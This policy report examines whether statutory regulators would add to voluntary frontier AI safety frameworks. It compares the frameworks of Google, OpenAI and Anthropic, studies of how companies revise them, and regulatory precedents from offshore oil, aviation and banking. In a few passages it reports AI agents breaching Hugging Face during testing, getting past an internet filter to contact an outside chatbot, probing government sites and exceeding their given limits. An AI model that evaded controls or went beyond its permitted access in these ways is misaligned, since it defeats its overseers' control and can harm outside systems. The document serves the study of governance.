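# Statutory oversight of frontier AI safety frameworks, and the developers it does not cover

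## What is a frontier AI safety framework, and what would a statutory regulator add?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, measure and limit the most severe risks from its models. These risks include help with building a biological weapon, large-scale automated cyberattacks, and a model that escapes its developer's control. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws that give these frameworks some legal force, and the US Congress is considering a law of its own.

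Without such laws, the company that writes the rules also decides whether it has kept them. A statutory regulator, a public body with powers granted by legislation, could take over part of that work. How much it would add depends on what the frameworks contain and which powers it gets.

### Frontier models, training compute and weights

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as generating text, images or audio. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the leading edge. Because that edge keeps moving, legislators have settled on a measure they can count, which is training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama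 and Chen, 2026) puts California's threshold at 10^26 FLOP and the EU's at 10^25. California's heavier duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days of uninterrupted work to reach 10^26 operations. The legal figure is a total, but people often confuse it with a speed because the abbreviation for operations per second is almost identical.

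Training produces a model's weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these as the numbers that scale the signals between a network's artificial neurons and so determine how an input becomes an output. Anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model. Some developers keep the weights on guarded servers and sell access to the model, while developers of open-weight models publish them so that anyone can download, run and modify the model.

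### Inside one framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, is a good example because it is current and fairly detailed. It covers four areas of risk. Three concern misuse by people: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The fourth, machine learning research and misalignment, covers the risk that a model could speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to manage it, or work against human control.

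Within each area, Google sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then determines the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. A model reaches the CBRN threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help, compared with a world without generative AI, to add expected harm "at severe scale". The highest research threshold is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. In April, Google added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels. A model reaches one of these when it is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control.

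Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations before a model's first external release to find out how close the model is to the critical level. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power because outside users will do the same. Google also sets an alert threshold, designed to show when the model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. A later version gets another full assessment only if it has meaningfully new or better capabilities and Google believes these could undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. Google may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

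Reaching a threshold triggers two main types of safeguard. Security safeguards protect the model's weights from theft or tampering, since someone who obtains them may be able to strip out every protection trained into the model. Google recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. For the misuse thresholds it recommends "Security Level 2+", which may include insider-risk teams, background checks and round-the-clock incident response. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can automate research teams. Google can still decide that lesser security is adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

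Deployment safeguards limit what users, or the model itself, can do with the dangerous capability. Google lists options such as training the model to behave safely, monitoring accounts, verifying users and patching jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). It prescribes a procedure rather than a fixed set of safeguards for each threshold: staff build safeguards, test them, and write an assessment of the remaining risk. At a critical level they add a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. For the misuse thresholds, this applies only to external release, while for the research and misalignment thresholds it also applies to high-risk uses of the model inside Google.

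Google's framework permits release only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Its one-paragraph governance section does not identify that body. The framework also gives no formula for "acceptable". Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and describes the aim as balancing safety with innovation.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more specific about who does what. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a model at Critical needs them during development. At Critical, the framework also commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would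 meet that standard.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated a model as Critical, the upper threshold, for the first time, because Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The thresholds can therefore burden a company, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result itself, and it had begun to rewrite the framework while Astra was under assessment.

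Other frameworks vary a good deal in how much they commit the developer to. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of 12 companies. All 12 have provisions on accountability and on updating the framework. Only eight state conditions under which the company would halt development, and seven cover capability elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do during testing.

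### From company policies to the first statutes

METR was also the first to propose "responsible scaling policies", the idea behind most of these documents. Anthropic adopted one in September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS counts 20 companies as signatories. The commitments have the four elements that CSIS found in every regime it compared: a written framework, risk assessment, risk mitigation, and publication of the framework, redacted if necessary. CSIS also ranks them among the most light-touch regimes, and suspects this is because they were negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit. Google DeepMind (2024), Google's AI laboratory,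 issued its first framework the same month.

The commitments may have helped the practice spread. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 and that most risk management remained voluntary.

California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed S.B. 53, a much lighter law that mainly requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act dates from 2024, and a Code of Practice spells out how developers of the largest models can comply. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories had to follow the Code from August 2025, with enforcement starting in August 2026.

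Legal requirements have already widened the range of harms that at least one company addresses in writing. OpenAI now keeps a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and the EU. Its definition of severe harm includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. In its own Preparedness Framework, the company reserves the term for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, which is not a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework.

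### Five jobs for a regulator

"Regulating frontier AI" can mean several quite different activities, and it helps to keep five of them apart.

A regulator can list the subjects that every framework must cover. This stops a company from publishing only a brief statement of good intentions, but the company still decides what to promise on each subject.

A statutory regulator can receive information, such as incident reports or summaries of risk assessments. In California, for example, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

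Inspection goes further than reporting. A company selects the evidence in its own report, but an inspector can demand records, question staff or test the model directly.

A regulator can also judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Suppose a Google model reaches the CBRN threshold and the company's reviewers find the remaining risk acceptable. A regulator without this power can ask whether Google carried out the assessment it promised, but cannot overrule the reviewers' conclusion. Of the five jobs, this one takes the most authority from the company. It also requires the most expertise from the state, in a field where the companies themselves admit to relying on judgement.

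Finally, a regulator can fine a developer after harm has occurred, or order it beforehand to withhold or withdraw a model. Acting beforehand matters more when the harm is a mass-casualty attack.

Existing and proposed regimes can be roughly ordered by how many of these jobs they include. Under enforced self-regulation (third column below), firms write their own rules and a public regulator approves, checks and enforces them.

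| Job | Voluntary commitment | Disclosure law | Enforced self-regulation | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set minimum content | Agreed with companies, not binding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Receive information | What companies choose to share | Yes, as the statute lists | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect | By invitation | Little or none | Yes | Yes |
| Judge adequacy | No | No | Yes, of each firm's own rules | Yes, before permission |
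| Punish or stop | No | Fines for failing to publish, report or comply | Fines and orders to correct | Can refuse or withdraw permission |

Real arrangements don't fit the columns exactly. The Seoul commitments belong on the left, as do the agreements under which, CSIS reports, five companies let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. This testing is real inspection, but it is voluntary. California's law is a disclosure law that also exposes a large developer to a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework. The EU is further to the right. Its AI Office can request access to a model to evaluate it, and a developer that doesn't sign the Code of Practice has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

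In the United States, licensing of frontier AI has so far only been proposed. OpenAI argued publicly for licensing powerful models in 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that by June 2026 OpenAI was proposing a federal evaluator that could not block a release, while Anthropic wanted a regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

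### Legal force, observation and coverage

Wherever a regime sits on the scale, it meets three difficulties.

One thing a statutory regulator would add is legal force. A voluntary framework is not legally binding, and the company that wrote it can change it at any time. Google states that it expects its framework to "evolve substantially". A statute can require a company to follow the framework it publishes, but if the company also decides what the framework says, the threat of a fine gives it a reason to promise less or to make its promises vaguer.

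A statutory regulator would also add outside observation. The facts it would need, such as test results, near misses and the uses of unreleased models, arise inside the company. Google says only that it aims to tell the authorities when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Observing models only after release would miss earlier incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was still testing them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI's account of its practices since then, reports that the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next, but the records and reviews are OpenAI's own.

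The hardest problem may be coverage. Laws with compute and revenue thresholds leave out smaller developers, foreign developers may be out of reach, and no one can recall weights that are already public. These gaps also affect the companies the law covers, because an unregulated developer can lower the standard for regulated ones. When Google assesses the remaining risk of a release, for example, it considers whether another publicly available model has the same capability and weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less danger.

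## How have voluntary frameworks held up without a regulator?

A company can fall short of its own safety framework by breaking it or by rewriting it. Rewriting is much easier to study, because anyone can compare two published versions, while most breaches would happen where outsiders cannot see them. Researchers therefore know a good deal about what AI companies have promised and how the promises have changed, but little about whether the companies keep them.

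### How much the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process, with equal weight for each of the four areas. The researchers marked each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion, and gave more credit for a firm promise than for a discretionary one such as "we may consider".

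Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding; Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational, since the older industries have had decades to develop their practices. A more useful benchmark is their "peer ceiling", the 54% a company would score if it copied its rivals' best existing provision on every criterion. The median company promised about a third of what its competitors had collectively put in writing.

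The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Companies could borrow established governance practices from banking or aviation, yet seven of the 12 got zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. The ceiling for risk analysis is only 39%, possibly because nobody has developed the necessary methods. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept.

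These scores measure whether a framework includes a process, and a badly designed process can still earn full marks. SaferAI also disclosed that it helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

### What outsiders know about compliance

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies of what frameworks contain, including METR's comparison and the SaferAI scoring. It also cites a study by Bommasani of whether companies kept their separate promises to the White House. Compliance with the frameworks themselves is harder to assess. Stelling and colleagues point out that without independent audits, outsiders can't distinguish a company with strong practices and little documentation from one that makes detailed promises but follows through poorly.

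Some failures are visible from outside the companies. Six companies that had pledged in Seoul to publish a framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not done so when Stelling and colleagues completed their assessment. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, which xAI published the following month, no longer included those thresholds.

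Failures inside a company usually do not become public. About once a year, Anthropic has an outside reviewer check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were sound.

### How the promises change

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) used a method that needs no inside access. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected public versions of the same 12 companies' frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Seven companies had at least two versions to compare. Zhu traced 710 individual commitments across 12 revisions and counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what it would disclose, or what would follow from a given result. Zhu then examined whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn about the change.

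Companies explained eight of the 12 revisions, and those eight contained 392 material changes. For 118 of these changes (30%), the explanation did not mention the change. For another 134 (34%), it named the general area but left out what had changed or in which direction. Zhu combines the two groups into a "silent revision rate" of 64%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no explanation for any of them.

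Companies also loosened existing commitments far more often than they tightened them. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it out of the framework's binding text. But companies also added 173 new commitments, 57 of them in a single revision by Meta. With these included, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes. Every change counts equally in these figures, so the loss of a promise to pause training counts the same as Microsoft's switch from six-monthly to yearly reviews of its framework.

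Companies were about equally likely to omit weakenings and strengthenings, but they described strengthenings more clearly. In Zhu's broad sense, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If only changes that the company left out entirely count as silent, the figures are 33% and 30%.

The main weakness of the study is the coding. No human apart from Zhu classified the changes independently, and the additional coders were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the sample. Two of them agreed only moderately with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum is 0.667. During rechecking, the share of changes that companies omitted entirely fell from 53% to 30%, while a broader rate that includes partly described changes barely moved, from 67% to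 64%. The broader rate is therefore safer to rely on, though it counts those partly described changes as silent.

Publishing a redline, a marked-up copy of the old text, is a simple way to make every edit visible. Anthropic has done this for five of its revisions, which Zhu left out of the 64%, but not for its largest revision, version 3.0.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling whenever it could build models for which it could not yet follow the required safety procedures. Later versions narrowed this commitment, but version 2.2 still promised to pause training of sufficiently capable models until the required security was in place. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, no longer makes that promise unilaterally.

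Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic will at least maintain its existing protections against the use of its models for biological and chemical weapons. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves has moved to the industry recommendations, which Anthropic does not unconditionally commit to following.

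Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have good safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival's safeguards are poor or unknown, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

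Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence to persuade governments to act, but US politics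 had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards may also be impossible for one firm to build. RAND describes its highest security level, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

In place of the pledge, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and on internal ones that pose significant additional risks. Each report must explain why the company decided to go ahead. Anthropic will also publish a roadmap of explicitly nonbinding safety goals.

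Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, see *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as less of a break from the earlier policy than many critics did. They point to an escape clause in a footnote of that policy. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but from the second version it let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. They also note that because reaching a threshold could force expensive safeguards or a pause, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached one. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not have kept.

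They are less comfortable with how Anthropic checks itself. It sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and its policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They argue convincingly that honesty is better than an empty promise, but honesty doesn't make the public any safer if the race Anthropic fears arrives. Anthropic seems to accept this. It writes in its policy that the best way to put its recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

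### Did all three leading developers retreat?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, makes the broader accusation in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the top three companies have all "walked back or worked around" promises they made about safety in the past two years. ARI lists no specific changes. If the three are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Zhu's side-by-side texts from the companies' own documents include at least one clear weakening by each.

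| Company and revision | Earlier text | Later text | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Pause training until required security is in place | Delay only under conditions that depend on competitors | Announced, with reasons |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Keep a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | Removed | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | Continue to enable external research and government access for testing | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Not mentioned |
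| OpenAI, beta to 2 | No such provision | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones | Announced |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | AI research threshold gives a doubling of 2020–2024 progress as an example | Threshold refers only to substantial acceleration from historical rates | Described as having "sharpened" the thresholds |

So the companies did walk back commitments, at least on paper. Google also removed the names of the three internal councils that oversaw its decisions, so its current framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function". But Google's next revision, version 3.1, strengthened 10 existing commitments, weakened six and added 11. Its retreat was therefore less steady than ARI's wording suggests.

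Framework texts alone can't show whether the companies "worked around" their commitments, because that depends on what the companies did. The most suggestive case is version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, dated 14 May 2025, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. Anthropic first activated ASL-3, its stricter tier of safeguards, that same month. Its stated reason for the change was that the relevant weapons risk came mainly from many people getting around a model's refusals, which is more likely than theft by an employee. That argument is plausible, but Anthropic weakened the standard just as it had to meet it. Rost (2026) observes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that no outside body could object to the May revision or demand a justification.

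### Pauses without a legal order

The companies have also paused their own work when no statute required it. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach and, according to *Path to Astra*, did not restart its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

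OpenAI went further in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), by the Press Trust of India, reports that an AI agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Soon afterwards it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given. Giving up a planned release in a competitive market is strong evidence that OpenAI's safety process can overrule its commercial plans.

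But the September pause began only after an agent had got past OpenAI's controls, and OpenAI alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. The reason for the pause is also uncertain, since the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links it to different incidents, from the summer.

Not every delay in 2026 was voluntary. ARI reports that in June the Trump administration effectively limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. A company that has just received such a request may well act on the next warning sign before the government asks again.

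Speed is another advantage of self-governance. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 2 April, 37 days after version 3.0, and the company had reached version 3.4 by late July. New York's RAISE Act, by comparison, takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. A company that discovers a new kind of failure can change its rules within weeks, but it can also loosen them just as fast. Zhu found five material changes in version 3.1, of which four weakened a commitment and one added a new one, although Anthropic published a redline marking all five.

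The US government's most recent step also relies on voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These address the area where Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between typical and best practice. In 2025 only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored well on having a board committee for risk. The accord could improve how the signatories govern themselves, but it is legally unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

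### Incentives and the missing comparison

The companies have mostly kept the safeguards they could afford on their own and made costlier ones depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic reports that it introduced its ASL-3 protections alone and at reasonable cost, and it has kept them. For more expensive measures, all three leading developers now take competitors into account. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them, Google can consider how much danger its model adds to what is already available, and Anthropic sets conditions for delay. Each clause is reasonable for a company that expects to lose ground by being careful. But together they allow one developer's lower standard to justify the next one's, as Stelling and colleagues warn, and no single company can fix this by writing a better framework.

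The main penalty for weakening a voluntary promise is damage to the company's reputation, and this penalty works best when people notice the change. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its pause pledge and, as Williams and Freund report, lost some people's trust. A company that removes a commitment without mentioning it will often avoid that loss of trust. Companies therefore have a reason not to disclose the changes that outsiders most need to know about.

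None of this shows what would have happened under a regulator, because no comparable group of frontier developers had one. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, but the company might have built them anyway to avoid a scandal. A regulator might have stopped companies from weakening their frameworks in some cases, but companies might also have promised less from the start if they expected to be held to every sentence.

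The events of 2026 are a poor test of pure self-governance because California's law took effect on 1 January, so OpenAI and Anthropic faced possible fines for breaking their own frameworks when they paused. The law also requires large developers to justify material changes, yet Zhu's silent revision rate was 60% for the three explained revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are far too few to conclude that the law failed, but they give a reason to doubt that the public will learn what has changed just because developers must explain their changes.

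## What happened when other industries put regulators behind firms' own safety rules?

Governments have backed companies' own safety rules with public enforcement for decades. Offshore oil became safer under such a system. In aviation and banking, regulators accepted companies' own assessments and discovered serious errors only after disasters.

### The theory of enforced self-regulation

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed the idea in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), an article on corporate crime, and refined it with the American legal scholar Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under this proposal, each company writes rules for its own circumstances. Public interest groups can comment on the draft, and the regulator approves the rules or returns them if they are too weak. Breaking approved rules is an offence.

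The company also sets up a compliance group to look for violations. The group's routine reports stay confidential so that staff can write frankly, but if managers ignore its advice, the head of the group must tell the regulator or face prosecution. Government inspectors mostly check that the group is independent and effective, but they also do some direct inspections to keep the group alert.

Companies may write better rules than the state because they know more about their own work. At one Australian drug factory that Braithwaite studied, about three inspectors from the parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date in advance. Rules for a single company can also be more specific, and the regulator can let the company change them without setting a precedent for the whole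 industry. Under a strict uniform standard, firms with old plants may find it cheaper to risk a fine than to comply.

But a company that can regulate itself well may still not want to. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is an enforcement pyramid. *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes a version in which the regulator starts with persuasion, then moves up to warning letters and civil penalties, and finally to criminal penalties or the loss of a licence. The regulator moves up when a company resists and back down when it cooperates. Most cases should end near the bottom, but only because companies believe the regulator is willing to use the penalties at the top.

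A regulator that works closely with the same companies for years may start to serve their interests, a problem known as capture. Ayres and Braithwaite would counter this by giving outside groups, such as unions, a role in writing rules and inspecting workplaces. This has worked in American coal mining, where protests by local miners forced the regulator to withdraw its approval of some mine roof support plans.

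Box-ticking is another risk. For about 90% of the dust-control plans they submitted, American mines just filled in the regulator's questionnaire. Ayres and Braithwaite cite this as evidence that approvals need not cost much, but it also shows how easily a tailored safety plan can turn into a form. They admit they have no satisfactory answer to companies that draft rules to evade the spirit of the law. They also want legislators to set minimum standards that companies can't negotiate away, such as a national limit on coal dust.

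### Oil platforms after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and Energy Secretary John Wakeham summarised its report to Parliament when the government published it (Hansard, 1990). Government inspectors had regularly visited the platform and found deficiencies, and the government had successfully prosecuted its operator, Occidental. But under the inspection system, inspectors paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. Frank Dobson, an opposition MP, said the Department of Energy had only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations.

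Cullen recommended that operators write a "safety case" for each installation and that a single regulator assess it. The government gave this job to a new division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Regulations made in 1992 require an operator to show that it manages safety adequately and has reduced the risk of major accidents as far as reasonably practicable. From 30 November 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation without an accepted safety case.

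HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that operators submitted 216 safety cases for existing installations by the first deadline. By March 1995, HSE had raised 588 issues that had to be resolved before it could accept a case, or that might prevent acceptance. In a sample of cases, only about 10% of the issues led to tangible safety improvements, while the rest led to clarifications or more information.

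That low figure gives some support to managers who complained about paperwork. HSE replied that operators had made improvements before submitting their cases because they knew experts would examine them, but it could not measure this effect. Some of the changes HSE did obtain were substantial. One operator replaced six mooring lines after HSE raised the risk of a catastrophic mooring failure, and one drilling rig's owner withdrew its case and stopped marketing the rig in the UK.

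HSE also examined 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough data to compare risks before and after planned work. The expected number of deaths across all 13 fell by 70%, from four a year to about 1.2. But the estimates came from the operators' own documents, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. HSE acknowledged that other changes since Piper Alpha had probably contributed. It estimated that compliance had cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

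No accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since. Such disasters are too rare for their absence alone to prove much. Leaks of oil and gas, which can cause explosions if they ignite, are a better guide. OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026) lists no major leaks in 2024 or 2025 and shows significant ones falling from 27 to 19. These figures are unvalidated, and minutes from HSE (2025) record that some significant gas leaks in 2024 were classified lower because of their location or limited potential to escalate.

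The system still depends on inspectors who check what happens on the platforms. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) reports that the regulator still finds serious failings in how operators isolate equipment, one of the main causes of leaks. Offshore safety cases are nonetheless the most encouraging of the three precedents, because the regulator could refuse to accept a safety case and could then compare the written case with conditions at sea.

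### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety standards for aircraft, and a manufacturer proposes how to show that a new design meets them. The FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, a unit of about 1,500 people did this work, and Boeing selected and managed them. Under an earlier system, engineers doing similar work had answered more directly to the FAA.

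Delegation saves the government a great deal of money. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending it would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Delegation can also coexist with a very good safety record. US passenger airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025.

The 737 MAX showed how delegation can fail. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input and relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

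The FAA had the power to examine MCAS closely but did not understand how important it was. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and an international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about it to assess it independently. A US House transportation committee investigation published in 2020 found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, while Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within about four. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure.

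After the first crash, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying even though it had evidence of the risk. Its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about four months after the warning. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and set penalties for companies that interfere with those employees' work.

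### Banks and their own risk models

Banks have to fund part of their business with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. In 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and banking supervisors, agreed to let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital their trading required. It extended this approach to loans in 2004. The committee wrote the formulas, banks supplied the risk estimates, and national supervisors approved the models.

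This fixed a flaw in the older rules, which generally required the same capital for a loan to a strong company as for a loan to a weak one. Supervisors also regularly tested the trading models. A bank estimated the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 100, and supervisors could require more capital if larger losses occurred too often.

But a year of daily results provides little evidence about a crisis that happens once in several decades. Many models also used only a few years of recent data, so calm markets made banks look safe while they were taking on more debt. The Turner Review, a 2009 inquiry by the head of the UK's financial regulator, criticised this reliance on the recent past. The Basel Committee acknowledged the same year that its trading rules had failed to capture some key risks. Heavy borrowing and dependence on short-term funding also contributed to the crisis.

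Banks also had a direct incentive to underestimate risk, because lower estimates let them hold less capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a study of German banks by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, found that loans under the banks' own models had lower risk estimates than loans under the standard rules, but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than estimated.

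After the crisis, the Basel Committee required banks to test their trading models against a period of severe losses. It added a minimum ratio of capital to total exposure that does not depend on a bank's risk estimates. In 2017 it agreed that a bank's risk-weighted assets, the total used to calculate its required capital, could not fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standard method. Banks can still use many of their own models, but there is now a limit on how much a low risk estimate can reduce the capital they must hold.

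### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

All three regulators had some expert staff, could refuse approval, and had far more data than an AI regulator would have today. They differed mainly in whether they could check a company's assumptions without relying on the company.

| Condition | Offshore oil after 1992 | Boeing 737 MAX | Bank models before 2008 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
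| Expert staff | Specialist division | Relied heavily on Boeing's engineers | Relied heavily on banks' models and data | Some public testers, few with legal powers |
| Power to refuse | Yes, and operators made changes | Yes, but the FAA acted late | Yes, but supervisors approved flawed models | Not in California's law |
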